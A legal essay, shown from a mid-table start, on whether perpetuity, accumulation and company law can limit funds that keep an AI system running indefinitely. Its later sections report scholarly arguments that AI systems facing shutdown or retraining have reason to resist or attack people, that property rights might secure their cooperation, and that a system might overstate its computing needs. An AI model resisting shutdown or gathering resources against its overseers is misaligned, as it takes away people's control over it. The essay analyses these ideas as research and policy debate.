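| Purpose trust | Applies only to a gift of what remains at the end; repealed in Delaware and South Dakota | Usually 21 years in England and in many American states, 90 in Oregon; repealed in Delaware and South Dakota | Applies in some states, including New York and California; repealed in Delaware, South Dakota and, except for charities, England |
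| Dynasty trust | 90 years under the uniform rule, 125 in England; repealed or stretched to centuries in more than half the states; never applied in Scotland | Never a general limit, but Delaware trusts must distribute land after 110 years | The same as for a purpose trust |
| Zero-member company | Never applied to property the company owns outright | Never applied | Never applied to the company's own profits |

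A purpose trust has no beneficiary whose interest could vest too late, so the vesting limit affects only what happens to the property after the trust ends. English law applies the limit even to a donor's right to get the property back, whereas American law exempts rights that donors keep for themselves. The official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* give the example of a painting that trustees hold for a museum until the museum stops displaying it. The donor's right to have the painting back is subject to the Act's 125-year period.

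The limit on duration is the real threat to a purpose trust. Section 18 of the English *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* preserves it for the few purpose trusts that English law allows, and the notes to the Act describe the permitted period as "equivalent to (but distinct from)" the perpetuity period. Simmons has called this limit the "sly and shadowy twin" of the rule against perpetuities. South Dakota's legislature repealed both the rule and the limit by name, which avoids any argument that one of them survived.

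Courts don't always distinguish the two. In *Searight's Estate* (1950), an Ohio man left $1,000 for the care of his dog Trixie, at 75 cents a day, with any remainder going to five people. The court upheld the gift because the money would run out in less than five years, even if it earned 6 per cent interest. Simmons thinks the court was wrong, since the traditional rule requires certainty about when an interest will vest and nobody could be certain how much the money would earn. Even the Ohio court's generous approach would not help the founder's fund, which earns more than its server bill and so may never run out.

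The vesting limit matters most for a dynasty trust, and most states have repealed it or made it very long. The constitutional bans on perpetuities leave some doubt about whether those repeals are valid. The Arizona Attorney General advised that, without legislation to enforce the state's ban, courts would apply the common law rule. If a court accepted this and struck down a 500-year statute, the period would return to lives in being plus 21 years.

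Gray's rule lets a trust outlast the perpetuity period, so no general limit on duration applies to a dynasty trust. Delaware's 110-year limit on land is an exception. The Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* counts the years separately for each parcel, starting from the purchase or the date the trust became irrevocable, whichever is later. The limit does not apply to charitable trusts or to statutory trusts, a type of business entity that registers with the state.

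The limits on accumulation apply to purpose trusts and dynasty trusts in much the same way. Delaware validates every instruction to accumulate trust income. Bermuda's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* lets a purpose trust accumulate income for an unlimited time. In England, a non-charitable trust can now accumulate income for as long as it lasts, according to the British tax authority's manual *Legal background to trusts & estates*. A purpose trust that must end after 21 years therefore has to stop accumulating then too.

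The rule against accumulations could still constrain the founder in a state with no accumulation statute. Simmons reports that lawyers mostly ignore the rule today, but that some authorities regard it as part of American common law. They reason that the English judges who stated it in 1805 were describing law that predated American independence.

A zero-member company makes the premise about trusts false. It owns its property outright, so none of the three limits applies to what it holds. Judges had extended the older English rule beyond trusts to options to purchase. That rule could void an option for the company to buy the land beside its data centre at any time in the next 200 years, but the company would keep the data centre.

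The law on companies that own property outright is settled. If Scherer is right that a company cannot survive without members, company law rather than the rule against perpetuities would end the founder's company.

### Moving the property before the period ends

A trustee facing a deadline may try to transfer everything to a new vehicle. Suppose an English dynasty trust begins in 2026, and in 2140 someone uses a special power of appointment to put the fund into a new trust. Under the English Act, the new trust keeps the old trust's starting date, so its deadline is still 2151.

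Delaware generally does the opposite and restarts the period, with exceptions for some trusts that are free of the generation-skipping transfer tax. This now matters mainly for land, and trustees have another way to keep land under the Delaware Code. If a trust owns land through a company that ceases to exist, the trustee may transfer the land to a new company in exchange for an interest in that company, so the 110-year limit need never apply.

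The trustee's duties are a more serious obstacle than the vesting limit, which a trustee could satisfy permanently by giving the fund outright to a company instead of another trust. In the founder's 21-year trust, her descendants are due to receive whatever remains in 2047. If the trustee gave the whole fund to a memberless company in 2046, the descendants would sue, and a court would probably ask what the trust had received in return. If it had received nothing, the transfer would look like an attempt to evade the limit.

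The descendants would have more trouble challenging a trustee who spent the money on a long hosting contract, because paying for servers is the purpose of the trust. At 4 per cent, the fund would have grown to about $15 million by then, enough to prepay sixty years of the present server bill if a provider agreed. A judge might still find that such a large payment so close to the deadline was really a gift to the system at the descendants' expense. This is an inference from trustees' ordinary duties, and a court could reasonably rule either way.

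A founder who plans ahead would not need a last-minute transfer, because the trust could be created in a state without the rule, as Simmons advises people who want long purpose trusts to do. Settlors of family trusts have done this on a large scale. Cronan cites a report that South Dakota trust companies managed more than $367 billion at the end of 2020. Horowitz and Sitkoff think states with constitutional bans cannot recognise such trusts, but this is scholarly opinion, not settled law.

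### An AI system as a measuring life

The founder might accept that a vesting limit applies and try to measure it by the life of the AI system. Her deed would give the fund to her descendants 21 years after the system permanently shuts down. If the system counted as a measuring life, the deadline would keep being extended for as long as the system ran.

A court would almost certainly refuse to accept an AI system as a measuring life. The judge in *In re Kelly*, the Irish greyhound case, thought that if animals counted, people would choose carp or tortoises that can live for more than a century. In *Fitchie v. Brown* (1908), a case from Hawaii, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted more than forty people named in a will as measuring lives but would not accept a corporation. *Understanding the Measuring Life in the Rule Against Perpetuities* (1974) suggests that this was because a corporation may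 never end. An AI system could last longer than any tortoise and, like a corporation, has no natural lifespan.

*Biscoe v. Biscoe*, a Maryland case from the 1830s that the 1974 article cites, is further evidence that legal personality would make no difference. The court held that an enslaved person could be a measuring life, although the law then treated that person as property. Judges seem to have required that the life be human, regardless of whether the person had legal rights. The exclusion of animals and corporations is well established, but extending it to AI systems is a fairly safe inference rather than settled law.

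It would also be hard to prove when an AI system used as a measuring life had ended. In *Love v. Wyndham* (1670), Justice Twisden compared measuring lives to candles. A gift could depend on several lives if "all the candles be light at once", and later judges explained that one of the candles must burn out last. But someone must be able to tell when that last life has ended. In 1901 an English court rejected a period measured by the lives of everyone alive in the world when the testator died, because nobody could have traced them all. Anyone who had kept a copy of an AI system's weights and conversation record could restart it decades after it appeared to have ended, so an executor could never be sure that the 21 years had begun.

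Fixed periods don't depend on the AI system's existence either. The Arizona Attorney General says legislators chose 90 years because it was close to the average period that actual measuring lives would produce. Where a time limit still applies, the premise that it runs independently of the AI system is therefore the most secure of the five.

A legislature could easily undo a perpetuity limit. The Uniform Trust Code already allows a trust for animals to continue until the last of them dies. If a state adopted the same rule for AI systems, a trust for an AI system could last until its last copy stopped running, which might never happen.

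### A gift to every future copy

Suppose the founder leaves her fund to "every copy of my AI system that anyone ever makes". Since a copy cannot own property, each one would receive its share through a small company formed for it.

The closest precedent is *Jee v. Audley*, in which the living daughters lost their shares because another daughter might be born too late. Someone might copy the founder's system in 300 years, so under the traditional rule her gift to the copies would fail for all of them, including those already running. She could avoid this by limiting the gift to copies running on a particular date within 21 years of her death.

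English law would save part of the broader gift. A court would wait to see what happened during the 125 years and could exclude recipients whose inclusion would make the gift fail. Copies made before 2151 might therefore share the fund, but later copies would receive nothing.

Frozen sperm once raised a similar difficulty, since a man's child might be conceived long after his death. In 1962 the property scholar W. Barton Leach proposed that the rule should treat a man as alive for as long as his stored sperm remained fertile. *Understanding the Measuring Life in the Rule Against Perpetuities* considered the problem smaller than it seemed, because few men had sperm in storage when they died. Copying software is routine, however, and a well-kept file stays usable indefinitely. If lawmakers applied Leach's solution to AI systems, the measuring life would again have no end.

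A court could avoid the difficulty by treating all the copies as a single recipient. A new copy would then add nobody to the group, and the recipient's interest could vest at the start. But that would require a legal rule about when two AI systems are the same system. The copies might also disagree about how to spend the money.

### Who receives the property when a trust ends

An existing company is a much simpler recipient than a copy that nobody has made yet. Under settled law, if the founder's deed gives the company the trust's capital without conditions, the company's interest vests on the first day, even if the company has to wait for the money.

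The founder could therefore comply with a 21-year limit without returning anything to human use. Her purpose trust would pay for the AI system until 2047, and any remaining money would then go to a company that the system runs. The trust would end on time, and the company's interest would satisfy Gray's rule. The company would still have to exist in 2047, and if it were memberless, it would face the usual legal risk of such companies. The deed could also direct excess funds to the same company if a court decided before 2047 that the trust held more than its purpose required.

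When a trust deed doesn't name who gets the property, the law usually favours humans. Under Delaware's land rule, if the trust also has no income beneficiaries, the land goes to whoever would inherit from the founder if she had died that day. But she can override this default by naming the company in the deed.

The company can also receive income that a trustee is not allowed to accumulate. Suppose the trustee of a dynasty trust must pay out the whole 4 per cent return each year. The company collects the money, pays the server bill and invests the rest. After 21 years the trust and the company together would have about $15 million, the same as a single fund that was allowed to accumulate its income.

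A vesting limit can even take property away from humans. The notes to the English *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* give the example of a piano that trustees hold for someone's grandchildren on condition that none of them becomes a solicitor by age 30. If one does, a charity gets the piano. If the perpetuity period ends without a breach, the charity loses its claim and the grandchildren own the piano outright.

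The founder's descendants could be in the charity's position. Suppose her trust holds the fund for the company on condition that it keeps the AI system running, and gives the fund to her descendants if it ever stops. Only the descendants' interest might vest too late. If the system is still running in 2151, they lose their claim, and the company keeps the fund free of any condition. Under the traditional rule, their claim would be void from the beginning. Either way, the rule against perpetuities would let the company keep the fund rather than return it to the family, as some people might expect it to.

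### A purpose trust that owns a company

A trust cannot own an LLC that has no members, because owning an LLC means being its member. If the trustee of a purpose trust holds the membership, the company has one member, which avoids the objection that it has none. An enforcer can also make sure that the trustee supervises the company. Anthropic's trust, which Morley and colleagues helped to design, is an example of a purpose trust with power over a company, although it does not exist to support an AI system.

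In a state with a 21-year limit, this structure would be worse for the founder's system than a company on its own. The trust would end in 2047 and the membership would pass to whoever was next entitled to it. If they were her descendants, they could take the profits and dismiss the system as manager, which would end its control of everything the company owned. A perpetual purpose trust in Delaware would avoid this danger.

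The founder could instead leave the company without members and give the trust only the right to receive payments from it. When the trust ended, her descendants would inherit that right, but it would be worth nothing if the operating agreement let the AI system decide never to pay. This arrangement would again raise the dispute about memberless companies, and a court might object to a payment right that seemed designed to be worthless.

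Either version could weaken a limit on accumulation. If the company keeps its profits, the trustee has no income to accumulate. Lawyers have known about this possibility since at least 1938, when the *Yale Law Journal* published a note, cited by Simmons, titled "Use of Corporate Device to Effect Accumulation of Estate Income". It is uncertain whether a court would treat the company as separate from the trust if the company existed only to save money for it.

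### Whether the reasons for the rule apply to AI systems

The main modern argument for the rule is against dead-hand control, in which the person in control can no longer respond to events. An AI system that manages its own fund can respond, for example by changing providers when prices rise or selling shares in a failing company. A long-lived fund under its direction might therefore be less wasteful than one bound by a deed written in 2026.

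This only partly answers the objection, because a system may adapt its methods while its aim stays fixed. If the deed requires the system to keep the founder's companion exactly as she knew it, her wishes still govern the money, and a capable manager makes them last longer. The settlor-trained trustee that the McGuireWoods podcast discusses has the same drawback, since living people would have no more say over the property than before.

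If the AI system pursues its own aims, the founder is no longer in control in any useful sense, so the objection must be to an owner that does not die. That is close to the original meaning of "dead hand", which, according to the historical account quoted in the 1974 article, referred to religious corporations that received land. A feudal lord collected payments when a tenant died and an heir took over, or when the heir was a child, but a corporation never died or had an heir. From the thirteenth century, English statutes restricted gifts of land to such bodies. Lawmakers worried about permanent AI funds would learn more from those statutes than from Gray's rule, which was designed for families.

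Human lifetimes are also hard to justify as a measure for an AI system. According to the article, people usually leave property to other people, and a period based on human life serves those recipients' interests best. A court has no such reason to measure the period by anyone's life when a fund has no human recipients. A legislature could still set a fixed number of years, but it would have to justify the number on other grounds.

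Cronan's preferred remedy for perpetual trusts would also work less well for a trust that supports an AI system. He wants courts to loosen perpetual trusts by modifying or terminating them, much as earlier judges let landowners escape the fee tail by losing a staged lawsuit. Landowners used those lawsuits because they wanted to sell the land. Nobody inside the founder's arrangement would have a similar reason to break it, because the trustee earns fees while it lasts and the AI system depends on it.

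The argument about fairness between generations is stronger for an AI fund than for a family trust, which at least pays income to somebody in each generation. If the founder's arrangement works as she intends, no later generation of humans receives anything from the fund, although people who use the AI system may benefit from it.

The concern about concentrated wealth may also be stronger, since the fund has no heirs to spend its returns. But the rule against perpetuities was never a good way to limit the size of a fortune. A 21-year limit would end a small trust that keeps a widow's chatbot running, but would not affect a company with a billion dollars and no human owner. Parliament's response to Thellusson's will limited size more directly by restricting reinvestment, but it still allowed a fund of any size to keep its capital.

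Most scholars favour some limit on perpetual trusts. Crawford joked in 2012 that it would be very hard to find a law professor who defends them. Scholars formed that view with family trusts in mind, and it may not apply to funds for AI systems. In 2026 Crawford proposed a cap on the resources of purpose trusts. This would address concentrated wealth more directly than a limit on how long a trust can last, but a founder could avoid it by giving her money to a company.

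## Other limits, and the case against limits

A founder can avoid a perpetuity limit by choosing another legal vehicle, another state or another recipient for what remains. Lawmakers who want to limit funds with no human beneficiary could instead regulate a fund's size, a company's lifespan, the people behind it or the tax it pays. Some scholars think tight limits would be a mistake, because AI systems that own property may have more reason to cooperate with people, or because AI systems may have interests that deserve protection.

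### Caps on what a purpose trust may hold

Crawford wants the law to reclassify and rename purpose trusts, and to subject them to time limits, caps on the resources a settlor can dedicate, closer oversight and stricter fiduciary duties. Existing clauses let a court remove money a purpose does not need, but a settlor can defend a large fund by describing an ambitious purpose. A cap of, say, $5 million would apply whatever the purpose.

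A legislature would have to decide when to measure the fund. If it measured only on the day the trust began, a $5 million fund growing at 4 per cent a year after costs could reach about $170 million in 90 years. A continuing cap would prevent this, but it would require regular valuations and someone to receive the excess. The founder could also avoid the cap by creating twenty small trusts that each paid part of the same server bill, unless the law added together all the trusts that served one system.

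An enforcer chosen by the founder would have little reason to report that the fund had grown too large. In *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries*, Crawford argues that when proxies enforce a trust, the trustee has power without being accountable to a beneficiary. A better enforcer would be a public official who received yearly accounts and oversaw the fund much as the Attorney General oversees charities.

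### Companies with an expiry date

American legislatures once limited the lifespan and size of companies. Early companies needed a charter, and many charters ran for a fixed term. Congress gave the first Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter in 1791 and declined to renew it in 1811. An 1811 New York law let manufacturers form companies without a special act of the legislature, but limited each company to twenty years and $100,000 of capital.

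A fixed term would apply to the founder's memberless company, which a cap on purpose trusts would not. It would also be easy to enforce, because a company that failed to renew would lose its authority to do business on a known date. At each renewal, the state could ask who controlled the company and whether anyone still benefited from it.

The second Bank of the United States shows how a company can outlast a fixed term. Its federal charter expired in 1836, after President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal, but the bank carried on under a new charter from Pennsylvania. The founder's company could similarly convert into a company in another state, or transfer its assets to one, before its term ended. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), wrote that the leading industrial states had dropped their limits on companies because they thought the limits were futile when a business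 could incorporate elsewhere, not because they thought the limits were undesirable. His account fits LoPucki's later warning about competition between governments.

The law would also have to name someone to take the property. When an LLC closes, it normally pays its debts and gives the rest to the people with a financial interest in it, but here there are none. If the law left the choice to the operating agreement, the founder could name a second company run by the same AI system.

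### A required human, and a register of names

A rule that every company must have a human member would prohibit memberless companies. If it traced ownership through other companies, it would also prohibit pairs of LLCs that own each other. The state could refuse to register a company that named no human member, and dissolve one whose last human member had left.

Such a rule would have to cover every type of entity. Fagan notes that the Model Business Corporation Act requires directors to be human but lets shareholders abolish the board by unanimous agreement. Control then passes to the shareholders, which may be companies. He also considers a partnership whose two human partners adopt a program's decisions and then withdraw, though he doubts that the partnership could lawfully continue.

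A human administrator, which Argentina's bill would require, is a weaker safeguard than a human member because she need not have any claim on the company's money. Her duty to supervise may also shrink as software improves. Fagan thinks that if a company prepares tax returns automatically and its software outperforms human specialists, a director could meet her duty just by checking that the software is up to date, since nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator by hand. A member who is entitled to the profits has a financial reason to look more closely. A rule requiring a human member would fail if she signed that entitlement away, or if the founder paid a stranger to be a member in name only.

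Any such rule depends on knowing who is behind a company. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small American companies to tell the Treasury which individuals owned at least 25 per cent of the company or had substantial control over it. The Treasury expected every company to have at least one such person. A memberless company run by software might have had nobody to report, which could have alerted an investigator.

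In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. The founder's Virginia LLC would have nothing to file. Because the Treasury made this change by regulation, a later administration could reverse it more easily. The Act never covered most ordinary trusts, because creating one doesn't require filing papers with a state. A complete register would help other rules work if someone checked the names, but it would not itself limit what a company could own.

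### Taxing a fund every ten years

England taxes many family trusts on each tenth anniversary. The charge is up to 6 per cent of a trust's value above £325,000, so three charges over thirty years take about 17 per cent of a large fund that does not grow. An individual's estate can owe 40 per cent at death. Canada taxes most family trusts every 21 years as if they had sold their investments. By contrast, Cronan warns that perpetual trusts in the United States can avoid tax forever.

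A periodic tax suits a fund with no beneficiaries, because the tax authority can act without a complaint. But a charge of 6 per cent every ten years costs only about 0.6 per cent a year. If a fund grows at 4 per cent a year and the economy at 2 per cent, the fund's share of the economy grows sevenfold over a century without the charge and a little under fourfold with it. Keeping the share constant would require a charge of about 18 per cent every ten years.

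The tax would slow the founder's $10 million more, because server costs also come out of it. With a 6 per cent charge on the whole fund, it would take about 80 years to regain its original share of the economy, instead of 27.

The English charge applies to trusts, so a company that owned the same investments would avoid it. The United States has a 20 per cent tax on profits that a corporation keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business, but that tax is aimed at corporations that retain profits so that their shareholders avoid income tax. A company with no owners has no such shareholders. To treat trusts and companies alike, a legislature would have to tax property that no human has a claim on, whatever kind of entity holds it. A founder could still move the fund abroad, though a tax on assets within the country would be harder to avoid.

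### Capturing AI systems that have no known owner

Fagan's proposal covers AI systems that nobody can trace to an owner. Someone might lose track of a program, or the program might create another with no record of its origin. An owner might also hide the connection. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan cites, noted that people might want to renounce ownership of a program while continuing to use its services tax-free. A tax-filing service run this way could undercut competitors that pay tax.

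Under Fagan's proposal, such a system on a public cloud would belong to the first person to gain decrypted access, who would then pay its taxes and answer for any harm it caused. If capturing a system cost more than it was worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty. Fagan would not make the government the owner automatically, because the government would not control the system until it captured it and, without competitors, would have little reason to hurry.

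The proposal would have less effect on a memberless company than one might expect. If the company is valid, it owns the AI system, and anyone who broke in and took the weights would be taking its property. Fagan doubts that such companies remain lawful for long. If a court held that the company had dissolved, his rule for traceable systems would probably favour the founder's estate, because it gives a system's output to its creator. But the rule is meant to encourage people to create such systems, and that is a poor reason to return property to someone who deliberately gave it away.

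Bounties might be useful if every record had disappeared and the system was still spending cryptocurrency. Whoever captured it could take the coins whose keys it held, but would not gain title to shares in a brokerage account. Unlike a wild animal, the system could also have other copies that would keep running after one was captured. The bounty would reward people for breaking into computers before they could be sure that a system had no owner. Fagan acknowledges that hacking laws would have to change.

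When a ship causes harm and its owner cannot be found, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest applying this model to AI, so that a court could seize a system's operating capital or "arrest" its software. They see this as a form of legal personhood, but Alexander and colleagues hold that suing a thing does not make it a person. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, the procedure gave the court power over the casks, whoever owned them. Either way, the procedure would help someone the system had injured, but it would not limit a fund that grew large without harming anyone.

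### Property as a reason to cooperate

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that some AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue over injuries. Their argument is about human survival and does not require the systems to be conscious. It applies to systems that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and are powerful enough to be dangerous but not powerful enough to win a conflict without losses.

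Under current law, a developer can switch off or retrain an AI system when a better one becomes available. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to disable it first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would be better off if neither did. In their illustrative figures, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

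Trade can change the result. Suppose an AI system designs vaccines in return for computing time, and each exchange is worth 3 to each side. An attack would end the trade, and 1,667 exchanges would bring each side more than the 5,000 it could gain from a successful surprise attack. The right to contract makes each exchange enforceable, and the right to own property lets the system keep what it receives.

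A strict time limit could undermine cooperation. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation emerges in their model only if the number of exchanges is not fixed in advance. At a known last exchange, neither side has any future trade to protect, so both have a reason to attack. Because each side can foresee this, both also have a reason to attack one exchange earlier, and so on back to the first. A law that took away everything an AI system owned after exactly 21 years would create a known last exchange, but ending a single trust would not, as long as the system could still earn and keep property elsewhere.

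This argument applies less well to an AI system supported by the founder's fund than to one that earns its own income, because a system whose servers are paid for indefinitely needs human customers less. But the fund's money is invested in companies that a war with humanity would ruin. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Nobody knows whether owning shares would affect an AI system the same way, but the trial suggests that an investor can acquire a stake in peace without selling anything to the other side.

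Salib and Goldstein accept that trade might eventually stop protecting people. Once an AI system had bought the resources it wanted, it would keep trading only if human work was still useful to it. They think human work could stay useful even if the system was better than people at everything, because it might pay people to maintain its servers while it did something more valuable. But if the system was short of energy, the energy that people need to live could be worth more to it than their work.

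Property could also make an AI system powerful enough to win a conflict easily. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to its rights. They would bar the system from improving its own abilities without human oversight and from spending money on weapons or political influence, and they might require it to record how it used its computing power. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped the system gain power, since the violation might not yet have harmed anyone. These penalties would only work if the system owned property it could lose. Such duties would restrict what the founder's fund could buy, whereas perpetuity law deals with who might receive the money and when.

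Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights, where they make a difference, are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that conflict is almost certain without rights. If so, granting rights cannot make conflict much more likely. It may prevent a conflict, or at worst delay it until the system is powerful enough to do more damage. Anyone who thinks developers may learn to control these systems has more reason to worry about making the systems rich. Salib and Goldstein also concede that rights might be hard to withdraw if granted too early. A trial period would make withdrawal easier, but both sides would then know when cooperation might end.

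Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* extends the case for AI rights from safety to prosperity. It argues that property and contract rights would help produce better economic outcomes from AI labour, which could make the people of 2025 look as poor to those of 2100 as the people of 1800 looked in 1975. In a 2024 response to *AI Rights for Human Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett supported the safety argument and wanted to go further.

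Other writers question the comparison with companies, which already have these rights. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, observes that supporters of the idea tend to cite either corporations or Christopher Stone's 1972 argument for the legal rights of trees and rivers, and that Stone's argument relied on corporate personhood. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, points out that American law historically reserved rights such as free speech for humans, but he expects legal analogies to eventually lead to some recognition of AI systems as persons.

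The comparison is weakest on who gets the money. A business corporation's profits can eventually reach human shareholders, but Salib and Goldstein's argument requires the AI system to keep its earnings, since otherwise it would have no reason to cooperate. The safety they hope for would therefore leave some wealth outside human hands, though this does not refute their account of incentives.

### Upkeep for a system with interests of its own

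The welfare argument does not depend on whether an AI system is useful or dangerous. If the system can suffer, or has other interests that matter morally, it seems wrong to end its upkeep because a trust has reached its twenty-first year. If a future AI system were what Alexander and colleagues call a non-fictional person, with rights based on its nature, it would be hard to defend a rule that took away its means of existence after a fixed period. But such a system could presumably own property itself, so it would not need a purpose trust. It might also never die, in which case no one would inherit its property.

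Salib and Goldstein doubt that rights based only on welfare would last. A right not to be arbitrarily shut down would burden people without benefiting them, so AI systems would expect people to withdraw it when it became inconvenient. They advise even those who care mainly about AI suffering to support property and contract rights, which people would have a reason to preserve. These rights would help less if a system had nothing to sell. An obsolete companion that nobody would pay to use might still have interests, but it could not use a right to make contracts to pay for its electricity.

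In that case, living people might take on the responsibility. Leibo and colleagues discuss the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor that has already fulfilled its duties by shaping their lives, and they care for it in return. A family might feel the same about an AI system trained on a grandmother's diaries and messages. Each generation would then decide whether to keep supporting the system. This would work well only as long as people remembered and loved the system.

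A system also need not be deleted when its fund ends. The founder's trustee could switch her companion off and keep its weights and conversation record at little cost, in case someone later wanted to run it again. It is unclear whether a long pause would harm a system that had interests, but unlike deletion, a pause can be reversed. A law that imposed a time limit could therefore require the trustee to set aside enough money to store the files.

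### A fund limited to running costs

A trust could perhaps protect the system's upkeep without letting the surplus compound. Suppose the founder's deed caps the trust's holdings at thirty years of running costs and requires the trustee to give anything above that to people. At $250,000 a year, the cap is $7.5 million, so the trust would release $2.5 million of her $10 million at the start. If the remainder earned 4 per cent a year after inflation, the trust would then pay people about $50,000 a year after covering running costs. Without the cap, the original $10 million would grow to about $196 million after a century, even after running costs.

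The limit does not guarantee the system's upkeep. If returns fell to 2 per cent and stayed there, the trust would run out of money in about 46 years. A larger reserve would be safer for the system but would keep more money from people. A legislature might reasonably allow a larger reserve if there was good evidence that the system had interests.

The people who received the surplus would have a reason to watch the trustee, which most enforcers of purpose trusts lack. If the trustee overpaid himself or bought unnecessary chips, they would lose money. But they would gain if he underfunded the system, so the deed would need a second human enforcer to protect the system's upkeep. The companion's users might do this while they were alive, and a professional could take over afterwards. An independent engineer, rather than the system, could estimate the cost of running one copy at a stated speed,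 because the system would benefit from exaggerating its needs.

The founder would also have to choose the recipients carefully. If the founder gave the surplus to unborn descendants, some of their interests could be void under Gray's rule. An existing charity or public body would be safer, particularly if its right to the surplus began immediately. To stop the surplus from returning to the AI system, the law would have to exclude any recipient that the system controlled.

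This design meets the welfare concern reasonably well and largely removes the concern about compound growth. It does less for cooperation, because the system would gain little by earning more if everything above its running costs went to people. The deed could let it keep part of what customers paid for its work while sending the surplus investment returns to people. Its wealth could then grow only while people wanted what it was selling. A very successful system might still become extremely rich, so Salib and Goldstein's restrictions on weapons, political influence and self-improvement would remain important.

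A founder could adopt this design voluntarily, but one who wanted her fund to grow for ever would not. If a legislature imposed it only on purpose trusts, she could form a memberless company or set up the trust in another state. A tax on surplus held for no human, applied to both trusts and companies, would give her less reason to switch from a trust to a company. The tax authority would then have to decide how much computing power the system needed, even if the system was better than any official at arguing for more.
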